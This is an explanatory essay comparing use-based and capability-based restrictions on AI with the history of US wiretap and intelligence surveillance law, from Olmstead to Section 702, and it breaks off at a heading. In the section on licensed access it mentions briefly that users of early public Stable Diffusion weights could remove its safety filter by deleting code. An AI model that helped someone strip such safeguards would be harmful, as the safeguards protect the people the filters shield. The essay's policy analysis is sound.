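# Restricting the use or the possession of powerful AI: the record of electronic surveillance law

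## What is the difference between restricting a use and restricting a capability?

Restricting a use means forbidding certain acts with a technology while still letting people have it, whereas restricting a capability means controlling who can build, sell or own the technology. Legislators now face this choice over artificial intelligence (AI), as they did over wiretaps, bugs and databases. The United States has about a century of experience with both kinds of rule.

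A use-based restriction lets someone hold a capability but limits what they may do with it. Under a speed limit, anyone may own a car that can do 150 miles an hour, but driving it that fast on a public road is an offence. A capability-based restriction covers building, holding, selling or obtaining the capability itself, whatever the purpose. Where the law bans private ownership of machine guns, a collector who keeps one in a safe and never fires it still breaks the law.

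AI can be restricted in the same two ways. A ban on using a model for mass surveillance restricts a use. The AI company Anthropic had a term like this in a contract with the US Department of Defense, according to beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. A limit on who may obtain the model restricts a capability, and it would apply equally to a police force that wanted to watch people and a hospital that wanted to read scans.

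Lawmakers have mostly preferred to restrict uses rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the AI prohibitions of nineteen countries and the European Union by target: what a system can do, what someone does with it, or what harm results. Prohibitions on what someone does with a system outnumbered prohibitions on what it can do by nearly four to one. The count excludes defense and national security. The British government wrote in a 2022 policy paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). ChatGPT's release a few months later raised doubts about whether that would be enough. Britain set up an institute to study the risks, but when Ritchie and colleagues wrote, it had still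 not regulated the development of the most advanced models.

### From building to acting

A rule can apply at any step between a technology and a harm. Someone builds the capability, and someone holds it and may give others access. Someone then uses it, and someone acts on the results.

In a telephone tap, a manufacturer builds the listening device and a police force buys it. The police usually need the telephone company's help to reach the line, and they normally need a warrant or a similar order, which a judge grants after finding good reason to suspect a crime. Listening in is a form of interception, which the federal Wiretap Act of 1968 defines as acquiring the contents of a communication through a device. The Act appears in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the US government's online edition of the criminal code. Contents are the substance of what people say or write,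 while metadata is the data around it, such as the numbers and the times. The Act also counted the identity of the parties and the existence of the call as contents until Congress removed those words in 1986.

A query is a search of the database where an agency stores what it collects, usually by a name, number or address. Minimization refers to the rules on how long the agency may keep information it picked up about people it was not targeting, and on how it may search and share that information. Both terms come up often under Section 702, a 2008 US law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the database too. An FBI employee who wants to search the unprocessed data for an American must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor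 or a lawyer, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

An AI model passes through much the same steps. A developer trains it on specialised chips, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes using "model" for these numbers and the architecture that combines them, and "system" for the product that companies build around them. Many safeguards, such as a filter that screens requests, belong to the system, so someone who takes only the weights does not get those safeguards.

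The developer can publish the weights, or keep them on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet. Customers then use the model and act on what it produces.

| Step | Example from surveillance law | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Ban on making devices meant for secret interception | Export controls on the chips that training needs |
| Holding | Ban on possessing those devices | Limits on who may have the weights |
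| Giving access | Court order before a telephone company helps with a tap | Identity checks on a hosted model's customers |
| Using | Ban on intercepting a call without authority | Ban on using a model for mass surveillance |
| Acting on results | Ban on disclosing what an illegal tap picked up | Ban on distributing fake intimate images |

One statute can cover most of the steps from making surveillance equipment to using what it intercepts. The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept a call, and separately a crime to disclose or use the contents of an illegally intercepted call. Its next section, § 2512, restricts the manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of interception equipment.

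Whether a rule restricts a use or a capability also depends on which capability is meant. The ban on interception limits what the owner of a listening device may do with it, so it restricts the use of the device. It also works as a limit on possessing a database of recordings, because police who never made the recording have nothing to search. In *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2011) divides computer surveillance into collection, processing by machine, disclosure to someone inside the program and disclosure outside the government. He applies the term "use restrictions" only to limits on what happens after collection. Kerr wants the law to rely more on those limits, but he grants that stopping collection has an advantage, because a government cannot misuse evidence it does not have.

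### What each kind of rule costs

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces AI through a chain of seven groups of actors, from chip makers to end users. Rules near the start of the chain restrict beneficial uses along with harmful ones. As the paper points out, a limit on chips holds back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work. Rules near the end can target the harmful act, but someone has to monitor what people do. Monitoring is hard at scale and may fall to companies with little reason to do it well.

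Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They multiply two ratios:

- The value ratio is the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses, times the average harm of a misuse divided by the average benefit of a use.
- The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, times its average effect on the misuses divided by its average effect on the uses.

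The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a measure is worth having when it comes out above 1.

Suppose a model has 1,000 legitimate uses for every misuse, and a misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a targetedness of 30, and the product is 3. A ban on having the model, if everyone obeys it, stops every misuse and every legitimate use. Its targetedness is 1 and the product is 0.1, so the good it blocks is ten times the harm it prevents. By this arithmetic, a complete ban on possession is worthwhile only where the total harm from misuse exceeds the total good from legitimate use.

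The formula describes only one moment, though, and a filter can become less effective over time. If half of the misusers it used to stop learn to get around it, the product falls from 3 to 1.5. A use rule can therefore look much better than a possession rule when it passes and lose that lead over the years. How fast this happens depends on the rule's durability, meaning how far it still covers the conduct it was written for, is obeyed, and stays in force.

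### Licensed access and tools with one bad purpose

Many real rules mix the two kinds. The most common mixed form for AI is licensed access, where the developer keeps the weights and decides who may send requests and for what. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish *user* restrictions, such as checking customers against a list of known scammers, from *usage* restrictions, such as filters on what the model will produce. They class both as measures on capabilities. By the definitions above, the checks restrict access and the filters restrict use, and the developer can enforce either only because it keeps the weights. The weights of an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion were public, so users could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

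Licensed access can also vary by customer. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) looks at how developers could give network defenders more access to a model's hacking-related abilities than other users. It distinguishes controls that weaken a model overall, which are easier to apply but crude, from controls on the cyber abilities alone, some of which need more research.

A government would need a legal basis to impose such a scheme. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concluded that no US agency then had the authority to restrict the publication of weights or access to hosted models, although agencies could regulate particular uses, as the aviation regulator can for AI in aircraft development. That helps explain the lopsided count by Schwab and colleagues, because existing regulators can often administer rules on use.

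Another mixed form bans a use and licenses exceptions. Under a proposal in LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a standing prohibition would cover certain government uses of AI, and Congress would pass an ordinary law each time it wanted to allow a particular system.

Bans on tools with one bad purpose take the form of capability restrictions, since they punish possession, but they define the tool by its use. Section 2512 covers a device whose design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications, which excludes an ordinary tape recorder. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs, as an AI counterpart. Such a tool has so few good uses that a complete ban easily passes their test.

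Compute thresholds, which are legal limits based on the amount of compute used in training, also restrict possession less than they appear to. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes, these thresholds determine what developers must do but have little bearing on who may obtain the capability afterwards.

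### Why surveillance law, and where the comparison is weak

Surveillance law is useful here partly because the technology it covers kept changing. Congress wrote the Wiretap Act for telephone wires and hidden microphones. In 1986 it added electronic communications but excluded the radio part of a cordless telephone call, between the handset and the base. In 1994 it removed that exclusion. How these amendments came about and how long they took offer some evidence of how a rule about AI will fare when the models change.

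The restricted party was also very often the state. Police forces and intelligence agencies had their own reasons to loosen, reinterpret or ignore the limits on their work, and a ban on government uses of AI would face the same pressure. Surveillance law also bears directly on AI, because AI makes it easy to analyse data in bulk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) argues for containing this power by closing old gaps in surveillance law rather than by restricting AI.

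The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges that oversees Section 702, requires the government to report every compliance incident it identifies, and some of the court's opinions are public. ODNI also publishes yearly counts. In 2025 there were 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702, up from 291,824 the year before, and the FBI used 7,413 search terms about Americans, up from 5,518. The government compiles these reports and counts itself, and they omit any breach that nobody noticed. Even so, few other fields have a comparable record of how officials behaved under a limit on a secret power.

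The most serious weakness in the comparison is that a wiretap does one thing, while a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, both harmless and harmful. Courts can expect an answer when they ask what a bug is "primarily useful" for, but nobody can give one for a model that drafts letters, writes software and sifts through intercepted messages. Even a single request may be ambiguous. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about how to hack a network, which could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff.

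The other large difference is that model weights are a file that can be copied, while a listening device is in one place at a time. A wiretap usually involves a telephone company that can ask to see the court order, but someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without any outside company. That makes it hard to enforce a rule on use or to undo a leak. Chips are more like the old equipment because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, a chip can perform only a limited number of operations, and one user's share is not available to another.

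Surveillance also took a lot of labour, because agents had to sit and listen. Some limits on wiretapping may have held partly because breaking them on a large scale was so much work. A limit on AI would not be reinforced in the same way. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that AI can combine several steps of a harmful process into one and remove delays that existing rules implicitly depend on.

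For these reasons, the history of databases is probably a better guide to AI than the history of listening devices. A database, like a set of weights, is easy to copy and has many possible uses. It is also prone to function creep, the gradual spread of a tool or a body of data to purposes beyond the one that justified it. It also matters who is being restricted, since an intelligence agency has a budget, lawyers and a court to answer to, and an anonymous fraudster abroad does not. The lessons of surveillance law about governments should therefore apply to governments that use AI, but they are much weaker evidence about private misuse.

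### Four tests of durability

Most rules apply only to a defined act, such as "intercept" or "query", so they can fail to cover conduct that takes a different form but causes the same harm. In *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's Criminal Division interprets the word to mean acquiring a communication at the moment it is sent. On that reading, someone who copies the same message from storage an hour later has not intercepted it, though another law may apply.

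*Is the rule obeyed?* A rule's wording can cover the conduct perfectly and still not change it. The evidence for this test is what people did, as far as court findings, audits and counts can establish it.

A year without reported violations may mean that everyone complied or that nobody checked. Since 2024 the Justice Department has had to audit every FBI query about an American in Section 702 data within 180 days, so a low number of reported violations is some evidence of compliance. There is no such audit for a rule on what people do with an AI model on their own computers.

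*Has the rule survived repeal and reinterpretation?* President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order with the 10^26 reporting threshold less than fifteen months after it was issued. That repeal is easy to date, but a law's status doesn't always show what is happening in practice. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, yet collection continued because the surveillance court approves the program's scope for a year at a time. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* explains that the approvals of March 2026 stay valid until about March 2027 whatever happens to the statute. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill. Section 702 is a permission, but a restriction can also diverge from practice if its text stays in place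 while the activity it forbade resumes.

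## Did limits on wiretapping hold against police and presidents?

Limits on wiretapping by the police have held fairly well since 1968. But when presidents or agencies wanted to exceed the limits on wiretapping for intelligence purposes, they mostly did so, usually in secret and sometimes for decades. The FBI kept tapping telephones during the more than thirty years that the first federal ban was in effect.

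### "Intercept" and "divulge"

American wiretap law begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Prohibition agents had tapped the telephones of a bootlegging ring on Puget Sound, and the defendants argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches and seizures. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the amendment did not cover conversations overheard without a physical trespass. It added that Congress could protect telephone messages by making them inadmissible as evidence.

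The Justice Department already had its own ban. The Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976), the product of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, traces it to 1924, when Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone found wiretapping "unethical" and forbade it. In 1930 the Bureau of Prohibition, whose agents routinely tapped telephones, moved from the Treasury to the Justice Department. Attorney General William Mitchell did not want one bureau tapping while another could not, so in 1931 he ended the ban and let both tap with senior approval. At first they could tap only bootlegging syndicates, according to Attorney General Edward Levi's 1975 statement to the committee (*Prepared Statement of Hon. Edward H. Levi*). By December 1931 Mitchell had added "exceptional cases" of other serious crime.

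Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 made it a crime to "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents without the sender's permission. Its first big test was the trial of Frank Nardone and three other men for smuggling alcohol, in which an investigator read out excerpts from 72 tapped calls, as Time's *Boards & Bureaus* reported. The government argued that Congress could hardly have meant to hamper its own agents in catching criminals, as *Lee v. Florida* (1968) later recounted. Seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), which applied the ban to federal agents and kept their wiretap evidence out of federal trials. A second *Nardone v. United States* (1939) extended the bar to evidence that agents found by following up what they had overheard. But the defendant first had to prove that agents had tapped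 the line, which is hard to prove when the tap is secret.

The Justice Department continued wiretapping by interpreting section 605 narrowly. Its lawyers read the "and" in the section to mean that listening in was a crime only if someone also divulged what was said, and they took "divulge" to mean telling someone outside the federal government. Under this interpretation, an FBI agent could legally tap a line and report the conversation to a superior, who could pass it on to the White House. Attorney General Robert Jackson told a congressman in 1941, "Any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires". His successor, Francis Biddle, told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, that he would keep to this interpretation until the courts decided otherwise.

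The first half of the argument has some support in the text, which does use the word "and". The second half is weaker, because section 605 forbade divulging a message "to any person", which includes an agent's superior. But the courts had little opportunity to reject it, because a tap that produced no evidence for a trial did not come before a judge, and the Justice Department was very unlikely to prosecute its own agents for following its advice.

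Jackson had been stricter before he wrote that letter. In March 1940, soon after the second *Nardone* ruling, he banned all wiretapping by the FBI. The ban lasted about two months. On 21 May President Franklin Roosevelt sent him a confidential memorandum. Roosevelt agreed that wiretapping was "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights" but said the Court could not have meant its ruling to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He authorized Jackson to approve listening devices against people suspected of subversive activities, including spies, but asked him to keep their use to a minimum and to limit it "insofar as possible to aliens".

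By Levi's count, the FBI had 67 wiretaps in 1941 and 519 in 1945, while Jackson's order was still formally in force. Attorney General Robert Kennedy rescinded the order in 1962, as he put it, "to reflect the practice which has been in effect since May 21, 1940".

Section 605 still had some effect in court. In 1950 and 1951, two federal appeals courts cited illegal wiretaps when they ruled against the government in the case of Judith Coplon, whom prosecutors had accused of trying to pass documents to the Soviet Union. The statute protected at least those defendants who could prove a wiretap, but it did little for people the FBI listened to but never charged.

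### How the exceptions grew

Roosevelt's two limits did not last long after his death. In July 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew the memorandum. Clark quoted from it but left out the sentence about keeping taps to a minimum and limiting them to aliens. He also proposed extending wiretapping to domestic cases that seriously threatened the country's security or put someone's life in danger. Truman signed, though the Church Committee thought he had probably meant only to continue Roosevelt's policy. A White House aide spotted the omission in 1950 and recommended going back to the original terms, but Truman never issued the order drafted to do so. Clark's broader standard remained in use until 1965.

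In 1954, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked Congress to authorize national-security wiretaps without a warrant. The House of Representatives amended the bill to require one. The Justice Department then withdrew its support, the Senate never took the bill up, and the FBI kept wiretapping without warrants. When Hoover asked the next year whether he had the legal authority to do so, Brownell replied that Roosevelt's approval was enough.

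Agents could also switch from wiretaps to hidden microphones, which section 605 did not cover. In 1952 Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told Hoover that he could not authorize any microphone that required a trespass, because of the Fourth Amendment. The FBI found this too restrictive, and in 1954 Brownell reversed McGrath's position. He wrote that national security might "compel the unrestricted use of this technique in the national interest". The rules required the Attorney General's approval for each tap, but Brownell did not require it for each microphone, so an agent who expected trouble getting a tap approved could often plant a microphone instead.

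The main remaining limit on wiretaps was that the Attorney General had to approve them, and officials often ignored it. Between 1960 and 1972 the FBI tapped nearly thirty Americans, including at least seven journalists, without a warrant because it suspected them of leaking secrets. At least ten of the taps lacked the prior written approval that the rules always required. In May 1969, after a newspaper story about American bombing in Cambodia, the FBI tapped Morton Halperin of the National Security Council staff three days before it sent the Attorney General a request. That tap ran for 21 months. Together, the taps collected a lot of personal and political information, much of which went to senior White House officials, but FBI memoranda do not show that the taps identified any leakers.

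Attorneys General also approved most, if not all, of FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover's wiretap requests, including the one to tap the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* (Margulies 2021) describes the relationship as regulatory capture, in which an agency gains control over its supervisors. The FBI had better information than the Justice Department, and Hoover had better connections.

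Some surveillance bypassed the Attorney General. From the early 1960s until 1973, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, kept a watch list that included more than a thousand Americans and domestic groups. It picked their messages out of its intercepts and often passed them to other agencies. No Attorney General approved the names, and for many years none knew the list existed. The NSA also obtained millions of Americans' telegrams. The committee concluded in another volume, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), that this violated section 605.

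Congressional oversight was weak too. When a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long began investigating electronic surveillance in the mid-1960s, two FBI officials briefed Long for about ninety minutes. The FBI then drafted a statement for him to issue, saying that "exhaustive research" had left him satisfied with the FBI's conduct. Long agreed not to hold hearings on the FBI. In an internal memorandum, the FBI noted that "we have neutralized the threat of being embarrassed".

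### What a wiretap order requires

Two Supreme Court decisions in 1967 replaced *Olmstead*. In *Berger v. New York*, the Court struck down a state eavesdropping law, partly because it let the police listen for two months on a single showing of cause. In *Katz v. United States*, FBI agents had put a microphone on the outside of a public telephone booth without a warrant, and the Court held that the Fourth Amendment protected the conversation. The Court left open whether the same rule applied in national security cases.

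Congress responded with the Wiretap Act of 1968, which lawyers often call Title III because it was the third part of a larger crime bill. It permits wiretaps and hidden microphones in criminal cases under the following procedure:

1. A senior prosecutor approves the application. In a federal case this means the Attorney General or one of a small group of senior Justice Department officials.
2. The application names a crime on the Act's list.
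3. The judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe, that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit that crime, and that the tap will pick up conversations about it.
4. The judge must also find that the tap is necessary, because ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.
5. The order lasts for thirty days at most. The police must apply again for an extension, and the judge has to make the same findings.
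6. The officers must minimize what they intercept. Minimization here applies to the listening itself, so they should normally stop when the conversation turns to something unrelated.
7. Within ninety days of the end of the tap, the people named in the order receive notice of it, unless the judge postpones this for good cause.
8. If the tap was unlawful, courts must exclude the recorded calls and the evidence derived from them.
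9. The judge and the prosecutor report the tap to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes yearly figures.

By contrast, FBI agents running warrantless taps generally recorded every call. Nobody told them specifically what to listen for, so their summaries usually included whatever they heard about the target's sex life or drug use. One supervisor in Washington disliked empty logs and told his staff to try to find at least one item a day. Until 1965, no rule required anyone to review a tap once it was running, and some stayed in place for years.

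The list of crimes that can justify a wiretap has been the easiest part of Title III to loosen. The original list ran from espionage, murder and kidnapping to gambling and drug dealing, and Congress has added to it many times. The Patriot Act of 2001 added terrorism offences and computer fraud, and the law that renewed it in 2006 added criminal violations of antitrust law. State police can also apply for a wiretap for any felony "dangerous to life, limb, or property" that the state's own law names. Congress's additions are function creep, but they were public, and each required a vote. They let judges approve taps in more kinds of cases but left the requirement for a judge's approval in place.

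Wiretap use has not spread as widely as the list. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* records 1,735 authorized taps, 873 from federal judges and 862 from state judges. In 51% of applications, drugs were the most serious offence under investigation. The total was down from 2,297 the year before, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), and from 4,148 in 2015. Much of the latest drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024.

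Judges almost never refuse wiretap applications. *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, shows that judges granted 73,006 applications from 1968 to 2018 and turned down 44, or about one in 1,660. They refused none in 28 of those 51 years. In 2018 they granted 2,937 and turned down two.

The refusal figures could mean that judges approve applications with little scrutiny, or that weak applications rarely reach them. Weak applications may be rare because a senior prosecutor has to sign first, taps are expensive (an average of $92,963 in 2025), and a defective order can ruin a case in court. Extensions give some reason for concern. Judges granted 1,242 of them in 2025, and in one California drug investigation a judge extended a thirty-day order ten times, which kept the tap running for 330 days. The reporting is also incomplete, since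 prosecutors had sent no data for 329 of the taps authorized in 2025.

Before 1968, state and local police did far more wiretapping than the FBI. In New York City alone they tapped 3,588 telephones in 1953 and 1954, or nearly 1,800 a year, according to congressional testimony by the American Civil Liberties Union that Margulies cites. At the peak in 2015, state judges nationwide authorized 2,745 taps. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because an order can cover several telephones and the official figures omit any tap that the police never reported. Still, the difference is so large that Title III probably reduced police wiretapping, or at least kept it from growing with the number of telephones.

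### The national-security exception

Title III left the president's power to wiretap unsettled. One clause stated that nothing in the Act "shall limit the constitutional power of the President" to protect the country against foreign attack, to obtain essential foreign intelligence or to prevent the violent overthrow of the government, but it did not define that power. The Justice Department nevertheless used the clause's wording to list five grounds for wiretapping without a warrant, including any "clear and present danger" to the government.

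In June 1972, the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that domestic security justified its warrantless wiretap of a domestic radical. Lawyers call the case *Keith*, after the trial judge. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that Congress had "simply left presidential powers where it found them", and that the Fourth Amendment required a judge's prior approval when the target had no connection with a foreign power. The Court did not decide the rule for foreign powers and their agents.

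The FBI obeyed promptly. According to an internal memorandum, the bureau shut off the taps covered by the ruling on 19 June, the day of the decision. One tap ran a day longer while officials waited to hear from the White House. The Church Committee found that by November 1975 every warrantless tap and microphone in operation was aimed at foreigners.

The FBI stopped the warrantless wiretaps that *Keith* forbade, but it made more use of the kinds the ruling did not restrict. It had 108 warrantless wiretaps in 1972 and 190 in 1974. Hoover's death in May 1972 probably contributed, because he had informally capped the number of taps running at once.

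### The 1978 Act and the wall

The Church Committee's findings led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). For most intelligence wiretaps inside the United States, the government now had to persuade a judge of the new Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the target was probably a foreign power or an agent of one. It did not generally have to show that anyone had committed a crime, although the standard was stricter for Americans. To rule out another Roosevelt memorandum, Congress also repealed the clause on presidential power in Title III and declared that the two statutes were the exclusive means of conducting such surveillance. In an emergency, the Attorney General could start a tap at once but had to apply to the court within 24 hours.

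With two procedures available, a prosecutor who lacked the evidence for a Title III order might be tempted to ask intelligence officers to tap the suspect under FISA instead. FISA required an official to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance, which courts took to mean the primary purpose. In 1995 the Justice Department adopted procedures that restricted contact between intelligence investigators and criminal prosecutors, a separation that became known as "the wall".

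The wall limited who could share information and direct an investigation. Officials sometimes broke this limit and sometimes applied it too strictly. In 2000 the government admitted to the surveillance court that it had made errors in about 75 applications, including errors about how well it had separated intelligence and criminal investigations. Margulies describes the fight over inadequate disclosures to the court before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks also found that FBI staff had misunderstood the procedures and withheld information that they could legally have shared. A confusing limit with serious penalties can lead cautious people to avoid doing things it permits, which gives its opponents a good argument for abolishing it.

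The Patriot Act, passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, required foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of a FISA tap rather than "the purpose", so that a tap could also serve a prosecution. In May 2002 the surveillance court tried to preserve part of the wall between intelligence and law enforcement by forbidding prosecutors to direct FISA surveillance. The government appealed, and in November a special court of review sided with it in the first decision it had ever issued. The wall was thus removed through a public vote and a published judgment. Jackson's ban on wiretapping also ended because of a fear of attack, in 1940, but without either of these public steps.

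### The secret program and the laws of 2007 and 2008

In October 2001, while Congress was debating the Patriot Act, President George W. Bush secretly bypassed FISA. He authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails to and from the United States without a court order when the agency believed that one party had links to terrorism. The wider program also collected metadata in bulk. Government lawyers argued that the president's constitutional powers, and later also Congress's vote to authorize force after the September 11 attacks, overrode FISA's exclusivity provision.

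The program resembled what Roosevelt did. In each case, a president facing a foreign threat decided in secret that a statute could not have been meant to stop him, and lawyers in his own government supplied the reasoning. The legal scholars Neal Katyal and Richard Caplan argued in a 2008 article, which Margulies cites, that the example of 1940 made the legal case for the NSA program surprisingly strong. When a president evades a limit without consequence, the evasion can therefore become a precedent that weakens the limit for the next president.

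Some officials inside the government resisted. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, concluded that parts of the legal advice behind the program were wrong. In March 2004 the Department refused to certify the program as lawful. Bush renewed it anyway, and then agreed to changes after senior officials prepared to resign. The public learned of the warrantless interception only in December 2005, from the *New York Times*.

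In January 2007 the administration put the interception under orders from the surveillance court, but the court soon interpreted its powers more narrowly than the government wanted. Congress passed a temporary law that August, and in July 2008 the FISA Amendments Act created Section 702, which requires no separate order for each foreign target. Section 702 authorized much of what the NSA had been doing without permission. The 2008 law also protected the telephone companies that had helped. If the Attorney General certified that the government had told a company the program was lawful, courts had to dismiss the lawsuit against it, and they dismissed dozens of suits on that basis.

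The 2008 law also tightened some rules. Congress repeated that the statutory procedures were exclusive. For the first time, it also required a court order to target an American abroad, which made the limit for Americans overseas stricter than it had been before 2001. The Church Committee had pointed out the lack of such a requirement in 1976, when FISA was still a bill.

### Why some limits lasted

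Optimists can point to the warrant rule for domestic wiretaps, which has lasted for more than half a century, through the campaign against drugs and the aftermath of September 2001. Congress never seriously tried to let the police tap telephones without a judge's approval. A more pessimistic reading is that limits failed whenever an agency pressed hard in secret. The events of 1940, 1946, 1954 and 2001 support that reading, as does the Church Committee's conclusion that "the controls on these techniques have not been effective".

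Both readings are partly right, but the pessimistic one puts too much of the blame on the agencies. Roosevelt overruled his Attorney General, and the White House asked for many of the taps on suspected leakers. Hoover sometimes held back. During the Long inquiry he had security wiretaps cut from 76 to 38, in case the senators asked about them. In 1970 he opposed a White House plan to expand surveillance, and President Nixon withdrew his approval partly for that reason. Hoover was protecting the FBI from embarrassment more than protecting anyone's rights, but his caution shows that the risk of exposure could restrain the FBI when its formal rules did not.

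Whether the limits held seems to have depended a good deal on what officials wanted from a tap. Police usually listen in order to convict someone, so they lose something when a court throws out the evidence, while an intelligence officer who never expects a trial does not. Section 605 is close to a natural experiment on this point, since the same text applied to the FBI in the same years whatever the purpose of the tap. The FBI largely accepted that it could not use wiretaps in court, but it kept tapping for every other purpose. Excluding evidence worked well as a way to enforce limits on prosecutors but did almost nothing to restrain intelligence officers.

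Limits also held better when someone outside the agency had to know about each tap and could object. Under Title III, a judge sees the application, and the target normally learns of the tap afterwards. With the warrantless taps, even the telephone company was told very little. A company representative in Washington testified that an FBI agent would tell him orally that someone had authorized a tap on a particular number, and there was no court order for him to check. The 2008 immunity probably weakened this safeguard further, since a company that receives a similar request in the next emergency can reasonably hope that Congress will protect it again.

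An outside judge is not enough if the judge has to rely on what the agency says. Margulies argues that the surveillance court can only be as good as the information the FBI and the Justice Department give it. The faulty applications from the years of the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations are an example. In a criminal case, a defence lawyer can later challenge the application, but most people whom the government taps under FISA never learn of it and so don't get that chance.

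Flat bans held up less well than rules that gave officials a lawful way to wiretap. Jackson's ban lasted about two months, whereas Title III gave the police a procedure they could accept. But the government bypassed FISA in 2001, even though the law provided a surveillance court and an emergency procedure, because it wanted to intercept more people, on less evidence, than either allowed.

Fear of an attack cannot fully explain why the limits on intelligence surveillance failed. It may account for much of what happened in 1940 and 2001, but not for the investigation into foreign lobbying over sugar import quotas that Robert Kennedy ordered in 1961. The government suspected bribery, and officials thought the quotas mattered to relations with the country concerned, but nobody expected sabotage or war. At its height the investigation used twelve wiretaps and three microphones. The targets included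 a congressional staff member and three Agriculture Department officials, and the FBI bugged a New York hotel room where the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee was due to meet the lobbyists. No judge had to approve the surveillance, and nobody planned to use the recordings in court.

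## Do agencies obey limits on searching and sharing data they already hold?

Agencies have often broken limits on searching and sharing data they hold, sometimes for years before anyone outside noticed. The FBI complied better after it changed its software and lawyers began checking more of its searches. But some searches never reached the lawyers because officials had not thought of them as searches.

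### The case for collecting widely and limiting use

The Fourth Amendment and the Wiretap Act mostly regulate how the government acquires information. Once officials have it lawfully, they can generally use it as they like. In his 2011 essay, Kerr argues that this made sense when surveillance meant a person watching or listening, but that computers can now find something important in a mass of records that individually reveal little. A ban on collecting the records would lose that benefit, so where the public need is great enough, he would let the government collect them and process them by machine, but strictly limit who sees the results and what they do with them.

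He illustrates this with an invented program set in 2030. After a terrorist group threatens the subways of five American cities, the government makes every passenger use a card that works only with the owner's fingerprint, and it records each journey. Computers mark ordinary riders green, people of interest yellow, and people barred from the subway red. When four yellow riders enter one Chicago station within minutes of each other, officers find them carrying bomb materials. The FBI then asks for the fingerprints to solve old crimes, and the president agrees on condition that it pursues only serious ones. The FBI solves murders and rapes, but also cases of mail fraud and tax evasion. One employee flags his wife's card to track her around Washington, and another loses a laptop containing millions of fingerprint records.

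Kerr thinks a clear rule against giving the data to criminal investigators, backed by good data security and harsh penalties, could have prevented the drift. But his story already includes a use restriction, the president's condition about serious crimes, and the FBI violates it. A statute would be harder to relax than a president's condition, but not necessarily easier to enforce. Kerr concedes that the only data the government cannot misuse is data it never collected.

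In *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* (2017), the law professor Ric Simmons examines five legal theories that might support use restrictions, including one that treats the government's continued possession of data as an ongoing seizure and another that counts computer processing as a search. He concludes that none of them can justify most use restrictions. In 2011 Kerr also doubted that judges could find such rules in the Fourth Amendment, and he wanted Congress to write them. He later gave judges a larger role when police search computers under a warrant. *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015) accepts that police may have to seize a whole computer and look through all of it, but argues that the Fourth Amendment should stop them from using files the warrant does not cover, except in an emergency.

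Simmons's policy objections apply to Congress as well as to courts. He argues that use restrictions discourage tighter limits on collection, leave the government holding vast amounts of private data, and sometimes hinder legitimate police work. The first objection fits the history of the telephone records program quite well, because a promise to restrict searches helped get the collection approved.

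### The telephone records program

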